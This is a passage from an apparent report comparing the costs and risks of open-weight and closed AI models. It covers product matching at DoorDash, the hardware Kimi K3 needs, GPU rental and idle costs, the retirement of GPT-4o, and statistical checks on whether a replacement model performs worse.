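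Closed models have also become cheaper since the switch. In September OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Sol at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, and GPT-6 Luna at $0.10 and $0.50. OpenAI told Franzen that these prices were permanent (*OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models*, 2026). ModelIndex.ai's *GPT-6.2 Sol API Pricing & Speed* (2026) lists the newer GPT-6.2 Sol at the same prices as GPT-6 Sol. GPT-6.1 Terra, which OpenAI aims at visual reasoning, costs $1 and $5, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Sets GPT-6.1 Terra API Input Price at $1 Per Million Tokens* (2026).

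With DoorDash's own search tool, Terra would cost 1.3 to 2.3 times as much as Qwen in this example, and Luna might cost less than Qwen. OpenAI intends Luna for simpler jobs such as summarising and extracting text, so it may not be accurate enough for hard pairs. Wang and colleagues don't report testing any cheap closed model, including GPT-5.4 mini, which takes images and costs $0.75 and $4.50 according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 mini*.

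DoorDash avoids paying for idle GPUs because its service shuts down when there is no work, though it takes one to three minutes to restart. The cost ratio per pair probably leaves out the engineers' time to build the search tool and maintain the servers. The break-even formula from the cheque study would include that time under development and fixed costs. These costs may be small when spread over billions of listings, but they would be noticeable for a shop with 50,000 products.

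### Routing by difficulty

With 20 candidates for each listing, a billion listings produce 20 billion pairs. At the 4 cents per pair in the example above, running GPT-5.4 on all of them would cost $800 million. DoorDash avoids this by sending only doubtful pairs to the agent. Wang and colleagues give a formula for the average cost per pair:

average cost = C + p × A

C is the cost of the text model, which runs on every pair. A is the cost of the agent, and p is the share of pairs the agent handles. The table shows the result in multiples of C for several values of p.

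| Share of pairs sent to the agent | Average cost with Qwen | Average cost with GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 7,001 | 50,001 |
| 14% | 981 | 7,001 |
| 10% | 701 | 5,001 |
| 1% | 71 | 501 |

Running GPT-5.4 on 14% of the pairs costs the same as running Qwen on all of them. A company that can settle more than 86% of its pairs with the text model therefore saves more by routing alone than by switching to Qwen alone. The two savings multiply, so running Qwen on 1% of the pairs costs about a 700th as much as running GPT-5.4 on all of them.

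Wang and colleagues don't publish DoorDash's share. It is probably well below 14%, because most of the 20 candidates for any listing are different products and many should be easy to reject. Halving the share cuts the bill almost in half with either agent, so a better text model is valuable even though it accounts for very little of the cost.

Routing cannot correct the text model's confident mistakes, however, because those pairs never reach the agent. Some catalogue entries have barcodes that also belong to unrelated products, and the text model relied so heavily on barcodes that it accepted such pairs even when the names clearly differed. On a test made up largely of these cases, it found only 20% of the true matches at 98% precision.

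DoorDash raised that figure to 69% by hiding barcodes at random during training and capping the score the model learned to give pairs with the same barcode but different names. A further model, trained on the corrected scores, reached 77%. Real pairs with this mismatch are rare, so DoorDash also made up extra ones for training. It has not yet confirmed the improvement on a fresh set of ordinary pairs. A more accurate agent would not have prevented these errors, so a company that routes by difficulty also needs to check some easy cases.

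### Where Gemini did better

The closed embedding model still did better in the first stage, retrieval. Embedding models turn text or a picture into a vector so that similar items have similar vectors. Wang and colleagues changed one part of the production system at a time and measured how often the right catalogue entry was among the 20 candidates. They tested mainly on pairs that a separate project had identified as duplicates.

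| Retrieval system | Right entry among the 20 |
|---|---|
| Production system | 93.06% |
| With Qwen3-VL embedding (open-weight) | 92.58% |
| With more candidates from each search before the final 20 | 93.38% |
| With added keyword search | 94.10% |
| With Gemini Embedding 2 (closed) | 94.27% |

Google's Gemini Embedding 2 finds about 17 more duplicates per 1,000 than Qwen's embedding. No later stage can recover a match that is missing from the 20. Qwen's embedding was also worse than the general-purpose text embedding already in use, even after DoorDash put a lot of work into its prompts.

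But adding keyword search brought nearly the same gain as using Gemini. DoorDash used BM25, a long-established formula that ranks entries by the words they share with the listing and gives rare words more weight. BM25 is free to use, so a company might lose very little by avoiding a closed embedding.

Pictures hardly helped. Image search alone found the right entry for only 0.4% of the duplicates, because the image encoder recognised brands and packaging but couldn't read the small text that distinguishes flavours. Gemini's lead over Qwen may therefore come more from product names than from photos.

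DoorDash tested only one open-weight embedding model, and better ones have since come out. On 1 December 2026, *OpenEmbed* (Xie, 2026) presented a family of embedding models with 0.8 to 9 billion parameters, trained on 51 million examples from 122 datasets. The largest beat the published results of paid services from Google, Amazon and Voyage on both DOCCI, a collection of photos with detailed descriptions, and ViDoRe V3, a test of finding document pages.

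On MMEB-V2, a broad embedding test, the largest OpenEmbed model scored 81.1 on images and 82.4 on documents. *See the Answer, Learn to Embed* (2026) lists slightly higher scores for Tencent's WeMM-Embedding-9B, at 81.9 and 83.3. OpenEmbed's advantage is its openness, since UCSC-VLAA's download page, *OpenEmbed*, offers the training data along with models in four sizes. However, like Molmo 3, these models start from Qwen models whose training data is secret. Google has also released an open embedding model, which *EmbeddingGemma 2* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports is better than some models two to twelve times its size.

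These results don't show that an open embedding would now beat Gemini at DoorDash, because telling two flavours of the same sauce apart is a different task from matching a photo to a long description. OpenEmbed's document score is more encouraging, since finding the right page often depends on reading text in a picture. DoorDash could find out by running OpenEmbed on the same duplicates.

It has a good reason to do so before choosing Gemini. Vectors from different embedding models aren't comparable, so changing the model later would mean recomputing the vectors for tens of millions of catalogue entries. Google could force that change by retiring its closed embedding model.

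## Kimi K3: the hardware a very large open model needs

DoorDash's Qwen model takes up about 35 GB of memory and fits on a single data-centre GPU. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, whose weights came out on 27 July 2026, takes up about 1,560 GB. It needs at least eight of the newest GPUs or 16 to 32 older ones, and renting them can cost tens of thousands of dollars a month. Smaller open-weight models can run on one GPU, but even these often cost more than an API if the GPU is idle most of the time.

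K3 takes images as well as text. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the model's download page, lists 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active for each token. The vision encoder has 401 million. In Moonshot's own tests, K3 scored 91.1 on OmniDocBench, a test of reading documents, slightly ahead of Claude Fable 5's 89.8. But on Relantic's photos of repairs and solar panels, K3 did no better than much smaller open-weight models, so a company should check that it needs a model this large before renting the hardware.

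### From parameters to gigabytes

The memory that a model's weights need, in bytes, is

memory = parameters × bits per parameter / 8

Moonshot stores most of K3's 2.8 trillion weights with 4 bits each. At that precision, the weights take up 2.8 trillion × 4 / 8 = 1.4 trillion bytes, or 1,400 GB. At 16 bits, the usual precision for smaller models, they would take up 5,600 GB.

According to Spheron, a company that rents out GPUs, Kimi K3's weight files come to 1,560.94 GB. That is 4.46 bits per parameter. The excess over 4 bits probably comes from scaling factors, which the software needs to interpret the 4-bit numbers, and from parts of the model that Moonshot stores more precisely. NVIDIA's H200 GPU has 141 GB of memory, so holding the weights takes twelve of them, rather than the ten that would be just enough at exactly 4 bits. These GPUs usually come in servers of eight, so a company needs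 two servers.

The model also needs working memory. Its attention layers normally store vectors for every token it has read or written and reuse them for later tokens. This store, called the KV cache, grows with the length of each request and the number of requests handled at once. K3 needs a smaller cache than most models its size because only 24 of its 93 layers keep a growing record, while the other 69 keep a summary of fixed size. Yotta Labs (2026) suggests planning for about 2,000 GB in total.

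| GPUs | Total memory | Left over after loading K3 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 H200 | 1,410 GB | None (151 GB short) |
| 8 B200 | 1,536 GB | None (25 GB short) |
| 16 H200 | 2,256 GB | 695 GB |
| 8 B300 or 8 MI355X | 2,304 GB | 743 GB |
| 32 H100 | 2,560 GB | 999 GB |

People have run K3 on the last three of these set-ups. The *Kimi K3* guide (2026) from the developers of vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running models, lists two H200 servers as a tested configuration. AMD (2026) tested K3 on its own MI355X GPUs, and the GPU rental company Hyperstack ran it on 32 H100s.

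These are minimum configurations for one copy of the model. NVIDIA uses 32 H200s in its instructions, and vLLM's *Kimi K3* calls for several servers for "real production traffic". Hyperstack reports that Moonshot recommends at least 64 GPUs or similar chips with fast connections between them. The connections matter because the model is split across the GPUs, which have to exchange data at every layer for every token.

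### What the hardware costs to rent

In Hyperstack's test on 28 July 2026, K3 was ready to answer 11 minutes after the software started, and it read a test image successfully. The test used 32 GPUs at $2 each per hour, or $64 an hour in total. Running them day and night at that rate would cost $46,080 for a 30-day month and about $561,000 a year. The 64 GPUs that Moonshot recommends would cost twice as much.

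Other companies charge more. *Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (Patil, 2026) gives Microsoft's on-demand price for a version of the H100 as $6.98 an hour, so thirty-two of them would cost about $161,000 a month. A long contract would reduce this, since Patil puts reserved or interruptible GPUs at 30% to 70% of the on-demand rate.

Huti and colleagues concluded that running even Kimi K2.5 locally has no cost advantage because it needs so much hardware. K3 has about three times as many parameters.

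### Why mixture-of-experts saves computation but not memory

Most of K3's parameters are in its experts. Each layer that uses experts has 896 of them, and the router picks 16 for each token. Two shared experts also process every token. Only 3.7% of the model's parameters are active for each token. A model does roughly one multiplication and one addition per active parameter, so K3 needs about 208 billion operations per token. A dense model of the same size would need 5.6 trillion, or 27 times as many.

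In practice the GPUs have to hold all 896 experts in every layer, because the next token may need a different 16 and nobody can tell in advance which ones. Software could keep the experts in the server's ordinary memory, which is much cheaper, and copy them to the GPUs as needed. However, the active weights for each token come to about 52 GB at 4 bits, and copying anything close to that every time would make the model extremely slow.

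The financial saving can also be much smaller than the saving in computation. Patil compared Llama 3.1 8B, a dense model, with Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active. On a fully loaded H100 with 8-bit weights, a million output tokens cost $0.24 with Llama and $0.21 with Qwen. At 16 bits, Qwen cost more, at $0.36 compared with $0.31 for Llama. The router takes time, and the extra experts take up memory that could otherwise be used to serve more requests.

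Some newer designs move part of the model off the GPUs. In September 2026, DeepSeek released a model with 197 billion of its parameters in lookup tables, according to vLLM's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash*. Each token needs only a few rows of these tables, so the server can keep them in ordinary memory without changing the answers. The model, which accepts images, has 511 GB of files but runs on four H200s.

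### What quantisation risks

A 4-bit number can take only 16 values, so quantising a model from 16 bits to 4 rounds every weight coarsely. The software limits the error by dividing the weights into small blocks and giving each block its own scaling factor, but the model usually still loses some accuracy.

Knoop and Holtmann (2026), in *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs*, measured how much accuracy two small open-weight models lost with 4-bit weights. On a test of general knowledge, Qwen3-8B's score fell from 77.3% to 75.1%, and Gemma 3 12B's from 62.0% to 58.0%. On mathematical word problems, their scores fell by 1.9 and 3.6 points respectively. The Qwen model's speed rose from 260 to 411 tokens a second on the same GPU. A second method, which rounds the weights but not the intermediate results, lowered Gemma's score on the word problems by only half a point, but it raised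 Qwen's speed by only about a fifth.

None of these tests used images, so a bank can't infer from them how many more account numbers a quantised model would misread. To find out, it would have to run the quantised and unquantised versions on its own cheques.

The risk is lower for K3 because Moonshot quantised it during training. From the fine-tuning stage onwards, the training software rounded the weights to 4 bits, so the model could adjust to the rounding. K3's published scores already include any remaining loss. However, users have little room to shrink the model further. Owners of small GPUs often quantise 16-bit models to a quarter of their size, but Yotta Labs advises that K3 mostly cannot be reduced below 4 bits.

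### What images add

Images add very little to the memory K3 needs. At 16 bits per parameter, the vision encoder would take up 0.8 GB, or 0.05% of the total. Image tokens also take up space in the KV cache, but in a recent design, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a picture needs less than a megabyte. The model turns each picture into at most 1,024 tokens and stores about 890 bytes per token.

Software support is a bigger problem. Lambda, another company that rents out GPUs, describes a K3 set-up that accepts only text, although the model can take images. Several of the fastest configurations in vLLM's guide also leave out the vision encoder. For DeepSeek's first V4 model with image input, the ordinary version of vLLM initially loaded only the text part and then failed, so users needed a special build. A company that wants to process images should check that a published speed or price applies to a set-up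 that accepts them.

### One GPU instead of 32

DeepSeek V4 Flash Vision, an experimental model from August 2026, has about a tenth of K3's parameters. vLLM's *DeepSeek V4 Flash Vision Exp* lists 285 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active. An 8-billion-parameter model such as InternVL2-8B, from 2024, fits on a consumer graphics card.

| | Kimi K3 | DeepSeek V4 Flash Vision | InternVL2-8B |
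|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 2,800B | 285B | 8B |
| Active parameters | 104B | 13B | 8B |
| Bits per parameter | Mostly 4 | Mostly 4, some 8 | 16 |
| Size of weights | 1,561 GB | 168 GB | 16 GB |
| Fits on | 8 GPUs of 288 GB | 1 GPU of 288 GB | 1 card of 24 GB |

The DeepSeek model can process many pictures quickly on modest hardware. On four of NVIDIA's GB200 GPUs, it answered the 1,000 questions of OCRBench, a test of reading text in pictures, in 313 seconds and got 83.5% right. At that speed, it would process 100,000 similar pictures in under nine hours. It scored 92.5% on extracting key information from documents but only 58.0% on handwriting.

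### Paying for idle GPUs

Because a rented GPU costs the same whether it is busy or idle, the cost per token depends on how many requests arrive:

cost per million tokens = hourly price × 1,000,000 / (3,600 × tokens per second)

Patil measured this effect with three text models, each at 8 and 16 bits, on one or two H100s. Requests arrived at random intervals, at average rates from 1 to 200 a second, and each had 512 input and 256 output tokens. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B at 16 bits on one GPU.

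| Requests per second | Requests per month | Cost per million output tokens | Compared with full load | Typical wait for first token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6 million | $7.60 | 24.4 times | 0.04 s |
| 5 | 13 million | $1.54 | 5.0 times | 0.04 s |
| 10 | 26 million | $0.79 | 2.5 times | 0.05 s |
| 25 | 65 million | $0.37 | 1.2 times | 0.11 s |
| 50 | 130 million | $0.32 | 1.0 times | 0.42 s |
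| 100 | 259 million | $0.31 | 1.0 times | 2.56 s |

Across the study, costs ranged from $0.21 to $15.25 per million output tokens. That range exaggerates the effect of idle time, because the two extremes come from different models, and the more expensive one needed two GPUs. For each model, the cost at one request a second was 17 to 36 times the cost at full load.

Few companies can run a GPU at full load, because users would have to wait too long. Patil worked out the highest request rate at which 99% of requests got their first token within 0.3 seconds and the rest of the answer at a reasonable speed. For the Llama model this was 25 requests a second, which made each token 18% more expensive than at full load. For the largest model, Mixtral 8x7B at 16 bits, it was 10 requests a second, which made each token 91% more expensive.

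Most companies would send far fewer requests than the one a second that Patil calls near idle. The break-even volume in the cheque study, 439,000 documents a month, is only one every six seconds. At that rate, with requests of the size Patil used, a million output tokens on the Llama model would cost about $45, nearly as much as on GPT-6 Astra, one of the most expensive closed models.

The same calculation is much less favourable to renting GPUs for K3. Moonshot charges $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, according to MarkTechPost's *Moonshot AI Releases Kimi K3*. A request with 1,500 input tokens, including an image, and 500 output tokens would cost 1.2 cents. To match that price with 32 GPUs, which cost $64 an hour in total, a company would have to process about 5,300 requests an hour, day and night. For 100,000 requests a month, it would pay Moonshot $1,200 or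 Hyperstack $46,080. K3 always generates reasoning before it answers, so real outputs may be longer, which would make the API more expensive but also keep the GPUs busy for longer.

Self-hosting K3 looks even worse when compared with a cheap closed model. Muse Ember cost $0.0009 per request in Roboflow's tests, and at that price self-hosting would break even at about 71,000 requests an hour.

Companies can avoid some idle time. DoorDash shuts its service down when there is no work, but this suits a small model better than K3, which took 11 minutes to start in Hyperstack's test. A company that doesn't need immediate answers can instead save up its pictures, rent GPUs for a few hours and process them in one batch.

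### Road cameras and a $1,600 graphics card

Owning a small GPU makes idle time much cheaper. In *Cost-Optimal Foundation Model Deployment Portfolio for Transportation Management*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) modelled a traffic control centre that uses AI for five jobs. One is checking 200 camera pictures an hour for dangers such as wrong-way drivers. The centre can pay for an API or buy an RTX 4090, a consumer card with 24 GB of memory, and run InternVL2-8B on it.

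The card costs $1,600, which the researchers spread over 36 months, so it comes to $44.44 a month. With 720 hours in a month, the rate above which owning the card is cheaper is

break-even rate = 44.44 / (720 × API price per picture)

GPT-4o costs $0.0077 per picture in this cost model, so a card breaks even at 8 pictures an hour. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open-weight model that another company hosts, costs $0.0002 per picture, which raises the break-even to 309. At 200 pictures an hour, the centre should buy a card if the alternative is GPT-4o, but not if it can use the hosted open model, which costs $29 a month compared with $46 for the card, including electricity.

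GPT-4o is old and expensive by late-2026 standards. At Muse Ember's price of $0.0009 per request, the break-even point would be about 70 pictures an hour.

All these figures assume that the card is the only cost of self-hosting. Multiplying them back confirms this, since 8 × 720 × $0.0077 and 309 × 720 × $0.0002 both come to about $44. The figures exclude the rest of the computer and the labour of installing the software, updating it and restarting it when it fails. The table adds an illustrative $500 a month for upkeep, which might pay for about one day of a technician's time.

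| API model | Price per picture | Break-even, card only | Break-even with $500 of upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | $0.0077 | 8 an hour | 98 an hour |
| Muse Ember | $0.0009 | 69 an hour | 840 an hour |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, hosted | $0.0002 | 309 an hour | 3,781 an hour |

With upkeep included, the centre's 200 pictures an hour would justify a card only if GPT-4o were the alternative.

The gap between 8 and 309 also seems to come partly from how the researchers counted text. They count a camera picture as about 1,105 tokens on GPT-4o and 1,000 on Qwen. At their prices, the picture costs $0.0028 on GPT-4o, so text must account for nearly two-thirds of the $0.0077. On Qwen, the picture alone accounts for the entire $0.0002. If they had counted only the picture for both models, the break-even against GPT-4o would be about 22 pictures an hour.

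Cheng and colleagues describe their accuracy figures as illustrative, so a real traffic centre can't use them to determine which model would miss the fewest wrong-way drivers. Their cheapest plan costs $34 a month for all five jobs, 97% less than the cheapest plan using only closed models. Most of that saving arises because GPT-4o was the only closed model they considered for the cameras. At Muse Ember's price, processing the 144,000 pictures a month would cost about $130 instead of $1,102.

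### How long before bought hardware pays off?

Other studies express the break-even as the time needed to recover the price of the hardware. They use a similar calculation, dividing the price of the GPUs by the money saved each day or month.

Knoop and Holtmann considered a $2,000 RTX 5090 as a replacement for GPT-5 nano, a cheap closed model. The card pays for itself in 292 days at 30 million tokens a day, but at 1 million (about 500 requests of 2,000 tokens) it takes 8,772 days, or 24 years, which is longer than any graphics card is likely to last.

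For large models, the hardware can take years to pay for itself even with heavy use. *A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment* (Pan, Chodnekar and colleagues, 2025) estimates that Kimi K2, Moonshot's earlier text model with 1 trillion parameters, needs 16 A100 GPUs, which cost $240,000 in total. The GPUs would pay for themselves in 8.7 months compared with Claude 4 Opus, then one of the most expensive closed models, but in 69.3 months, almost six years, compared with GPT-5. These estimates assume that the GPUs run at full capacity throughout working hours, and they exclude staff costs.

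API prices have fallen so far since then that the company might never recover the cost of its GPUs. Pan and colleagues estimate that the 16 A100s could produce about 507 million tokens a month. At Muse Ember's prices, and assuming, as they do, two output tokens for every input token, the same volume would cost about $186. Electricity for the GPUs would cost around $160, so the company would save about $26 a month on an investment of $240,000.

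In the same study, small models pay for themselves sooner, within about three months on a $2,000 card. But that estimate again assumes a fully used card, and it compares the small models with closed models that cost at least $1.25 per million input tokens. An organisation with a steady stream of pictures and someone already on staff to look after the computer could still save money with an 8-billion-parameter model. It is hard to make a similar case for K3 on cost alone.

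### Renting the model instead of the GPUs

Hosting companies let customers use open-weight models without paying for idle GPUs. A host keeps its GPUs busy by combining requests from many customers. In Patil's measurements, going from 1 request a second to 25 cut the cost per token by 95%. A host can pass on part of such a saving even if each customer sends only a few requests an hour.

The City University of New York, which has about 225,000 students, uses open-weight models in this way. Its CUNY AI Lab buys access through Amazon Bedrock, Cloudflare and OpenRouter. In July 2026, the lab found that its open-weight models cost $0.87 to $4.40 per million output tokens, while leading closed models cost $12 to $30.

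The comparison leaves out cheap closed models, and by November Muse Ember cost $0.50. Prices for hosted open-weight models vary just as widely. Doubleword charges $0.18 per million output tokens for the text version of DeepSeek V4 Flash, or $0.09 if the customer can wait up to a day. DeepSeek itself charges $0.22 per million input tokens and $0.66 per million output tokens for the version that takes images, according to LLM Reference. It bills a picture as at most 384 tokens, so a thousand pictures cost at most about 8 cents before any text. At the other extreme, K3's output price of $15 is higher than the $10 Google charges for Gemini 4 Argon.

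The CUNY lab also values being able to change hosts without changing models. Several clouds may also sell the same closed model, but its supplier decides which clouds can offer it and can withdraw the model from all of them.

In exchange, customers give up much of the control that self-hosting offers. As with a closed API, the host receives every image and decides how the model runs, including whether the model accepts images. Customers can fine-tune it only if the host offers that service, and they can't examine the model's internal calculations through an ordinary API. A host can also drop a model that few people use, as happened to Molmo 2 on OpenRouter.

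Customers who lose a host can still download the weights and run the model themselves. This takes a $1,600 graphics card and some technical skill for an 8-billion-parameter model, but at least eight very large GPUs for K3. A small organisation that uses K3 therefore depends on some company continuing to host it.

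## GPT-4o: what happens when a supplier retires a model

OpenAI has never published GPT-4o's weights, unlike Moonshot AI with Kimi K3, so customers can use GPT-4o only as long as OpenAI or its partner Microsoft runs it. On 14 January 2027, OpenAI will shut down the last two GPT-4o versions in its API that read images. It gave three months' notice, half of what its policy promises, and in that time customers have to choose a replacement, adapt their software and check that the new model reads their images as well as the old one.

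### From launch to shutdown

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024 as its main model for text, images and sound (OpenAI, *Hello GPT‑4o*, 2024). Three months later, it began letting customers fine-tune the model (OpenAI, *Fine-tuning now available for GPT‑4o*, 2024).

ChatGPT users first lost GPT-4o in August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5. The programmer and blogger Willison (2025) noted that there was no transition period. Once an account had GPT-5, the older models were gone, and old GPT-4o chats opened in GPT-5. Many users complained, and within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for all paying subscribers. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that if OpenAI ever retired the model, it would give "plenty of notice".

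In *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January 2026 that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February, giving users 15 days' notice. It explained that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. Business, enterprise and education customers could keep using it until 3 April in custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT with a customer's own instructions.

The API had a separate timetable, set out in OpenAI's deprecation notices.

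| Access to GPT-4o | Announced | Ends | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, first removal (soon reversed) | August 2025 | August 2025 | None |
| ChatGPT, second removal | 29 January 2026 | 13 February 2026 | 15 days |
| API, "chatgpt-4o-latest" | 18 November 2025 | 17 February 2026 | 3 months |
| API, snapshot of 13 May 2024 | 22 April 2026 | 23 October 2026 | 6 months |
| API, snapshots of 6 August and 20 November 2024 | 14 October 2026 | 14 January 2027 | 3 months |

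The October shutdown went ahead, Batista reported four days later in *Fim de uma era* (2026). Digital Matters points out in *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) that OpenAI has given no reason for the short notice on the last two snapshots. Its policy allows a faster timeline for safety or compliance concerns, but the notice mentions none. The January date was still in place on 26 November, according to Digital Matters' *AI Model Deadlines, December 15 to January 22* (2026).

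### Snapshots and moving names

A customer's software has to name a model in every request. A snapshot name such as "gpt-4o-2024-08-06" always refers to the same version. A moving name refers to whichever version the supplier currently prefers. For example, Google switched "gemini-flash-latest" to Gemini 3 Flash on 21 January 2026 and to Gemini 3.5 Flash on 19 May. Customers who use a moving name get newer models automatically, but their results can change suddenly.

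Most website plug-ins use undated names such as "gpt-4o", according to Digital Matters, and OpenAI's model pages don't specify which snapshot each name currently points to. Many small organisations therefore probably don't know exactly which version they are using, or that OpenAI is about to retire it.

At OpenAI and Anthropic, requests to a retired model fail. Google often redirects them to a newer model. On 8 October 2026 it announced that it had replaced Gemini 3.7 Flash, then eight weeks old, with Gemini 3.8 Flash and was already redirecting requests. Microsoft also upgrades many deployments automatically. On 31 March 2026 it moved standard deployments of two GPT-4o snapshots to GPT-5.1. Customers can turn these upgrades off, but then their service stops on the retirement date.

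A failed request is easy to notice, whereas redirecting it keeps the software running on a model that the customer may never have tested. Redirection is probably better for a shop that generates product captions, but an error message would be safer for a company that pays out money based on cheque images.

Redirecting requests from one model to another can also affect published tests. Roboflow names Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge for three of the five tasks in Vision Evals, but Google began redirecting requests for that model to Gemini 3.6 Flash on 8 October. Unless Roboflow reached the older model another way, Gemini 3.6 Flash was the judge in the November edition.

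### How much notice suppliers give

The table compares what four suppliers promise for ordinary, generally available models with what they did in a recent case.

| Supplier | Promise | Recent case |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | At least 6 months | GPT-4o: 3 months |
| Anthropic | At least 60 days | Claude Opus 4.5: 60 days |
| Microsoft | End date set at launch, usually 18 months ahead, and a reminder at least 60 days before | GPT-5: 18 months |
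| Google (Gemini API) | No minimum in its release notes | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 29 days |

OpenAI may retire preview models with much less notice, about two weeks, and advises against using them for important work. Google Cloud, which sells Gemini models to businesses separately, has a policy of announcing a stable model's retirement date once the next stable version is out.

Suppliers can change these promises. In late 2024, Anthropic promised at least six months' notice and guaranteed availability for at least a year from launch (*Model Deprecations*). It now promises 60 days' notice, though it still lists a tentative earliest retirement date about a year after each launch (*Model deprecations*).

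Google told customers on 18 September 2026 that its Gemini 2.5 models were "not deprecated" and would run until further notice. It deprecated Gemini 2.5 Pro 45 days later and began redirecting requests for it to Gemini 3.8 Flash on 1 December, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which collects suppliers' announcements.

Gemini 4 Argon will be available for an even shorter time. Google launched it on 13 October as its most capable model for complex work, and on 15 December will start redirecting requests for it to Gemini 4 Carbon. The introductory prices for both models ended on 30 November. Each now costs $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, twice as much as before and more than Kimi K3.

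Customers can't always make full use of a long notice period, because the best replacement may not exist when the period begins. In June 2026, OpenAI announced that it would shut down GPT-5 in December and recommended GPT-5.6 Sol as the replacement. It later changed the recommendation to GPT-6.1 Sol, so customers who had already tested GPT-5.6 Sol might have wanted to test again. For this reason, Microsoft waits until 90 to 120 days before retirement to name a replacement.

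### What a customer has to redo

OpenAI recommends GPT-6 Luna in place of GPT-4o. Luna costs less per token, and changing the model name in the software takes a minute. But by default, Luna generates reasoning before it answers, which can make it slower and use more tokens. Digital Matters warns that Luna can also break older plug-ins that let the model trigger actions in other software.

The prompts need attention first. A prompt used for two years often contains instructions that correct for the old model's tendencies, and the new model will have different tendencies. DoorDash, for example, had to add two instructions when it chose to switch models.

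Settings may stop working too. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each token, and many customers set it to zero to make answers about the same picture as consistent as possible. Anthropic removed this setting from the version of its API dated 21 October 2026, and requests that include it now return an error. Google has also deprecated it for Gemini.

The customer next has to check the output. A new model might write dates in another format, leave out an empty field instead of marking it as blank, or add a sentence before the data. The answer would still be correct to a human reader, but any of these changes could stop a payment system from reading it. The customer then has to measure accuracy again, and at a bank or hospital the people who approved the old model may have to approve the new one.

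Some customers also have to move their tests. OpenAI's Evals platform, where customers could store test questions and run them on different models, became read-only on 31 October, about two weeks after the GPT-4o notice. OpenAI scheduled the platform to shut down on 30 November and recommends a separate program, Promptfoo.

A fine-tuned version of GPT-4o stops working on the same day as its base model. The customer can't retrain it on a newer OpenAI model because, according to Digital Matters, the company is closing its fine-tuning service and has brought forward the last day for new training from 6 January to 15 December. Microsoft plans to run fine-tuned versions of the August 2024 snapshot until 1 October 2027, but only for customers who tuned the model through Microsoft.

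The labelled examples are still valuable. A company could use them to tune an open-weight model, and no supplier could retire the result.

### How large a difference is more than chance?

Suppose a company tests models on 750 labelled documents, as many as John Hancock used, and the old model reads 90% of them correctly. If the new model reads 88% correctly, is it worse?

A score on 750 documents is only an estimate of how the model would do on all the company's documents. Its standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance, is

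√(0.9 × 0.1 / 750) ≈ 0.011, or 1.1 percentage points

If the company tests each model on a separate set of 750 documents, the difference between the scores has a standard error of √2 × 1.1, or about 1.55 points. A difference is usually considered clear if it is at least 1.96 times its standard error. Here that threshold is 3.0 points, or about 23 documents, so a drop from 90% to 88% could easily be chance. For a 1-point drop to meet the threshold, the company would need about 6,900 documents for each model.

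Testing both models on the same documents works much better. Documents that both models get right, or both get wrong, reveal nothing about which is better, so the company can ignore them. If *d* is the number of documents that exactly one model gets right and *n* is the total, then

smallest clear difference ≈ 1.96 × √*d* / *n*

| Documents that only one model gets right | Smallest clear difference |
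|---|---|
| 135 | 3.0 points |
| 75 | 2.3 points |
| 25 | 1.3 points |

The first row assumes the models' errors are unrelated and gives the same 3 points as separate sets. In practice, two models usually make errors on the same smudged or crooked pages, so *d* is smaller.

Suppose the old model gets 675 documents right and the new one 660, a drop of 2 points. If the new model fails on 20 documents that the old one got right and succeeds on 5 that the old one got wrong, the drop is clear, because two equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven only about 0.4% of the time. If the split is 45 to 30, the drop is still 2 points, but two equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven about 10% of the time.

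The company can also look at the 20 new failures. If they all involve dates, one more instruction may fix them. Even an unchanged score can hide new errors, because the new model may have fixed 40 old ones and introduced 40 others that the clerks have not learned to look for.

To compare the models on the same documents, the company must run the old one before the supplier shuts it down, or have kept its answers. A model can give different answers to the same picture, so the company should run the old model twice and count the documents whose answers change, which shows how much disagreement is normal. At GPT-4o's price in the traffic study, each run of 750 documents would cost less than $6.

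### Changes without notice

Customers have long suspected that suppliers alter models without telling them. Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023). In the first edition of the study, GPT-4's accuracy on questions about prime numbers fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, and the share of its programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%.

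The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that these tests measured changed behaviour, not lost ability. The first test used only prime numbers, so a model would get full marks by always guessing "prime" and none by always guessing "not prime". In the programming test, the June version added formatting marks around its code, and the researchers ran the code without removing them.

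The objection is right about the programs, which were not necessarily worse, but it is less convincing for the number questions. When Chen and colleagues repeated the test with an equal mix of prime and other numbers, accuracy still fell from 84% to 51%, about what guessing would give. They attributed this partly to the June version being less likely to work through the steps when asked. The cause matters little to a customer, because software that expects plain code fails whether the model has lost an ability or only changed its behaviour.

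A snapshot name protects against a change of version, but not against faults in how the supplier runs that version. In *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025), Anthropic described three such faults that lowered the quality of Claude's answers in August and early September. One sent requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs, affecting about 0.8% of the model's requests at first and 16% in the worst hour. A second occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions, and a third sometimes excluded the most probable next token.

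Anthropic said it never lowers quality because of high demand. Its own tests had missed the faults, and users complained weeks before the company explained them. Each fault affected only some requests, so one customer could have had poor results while another noticed nothing.

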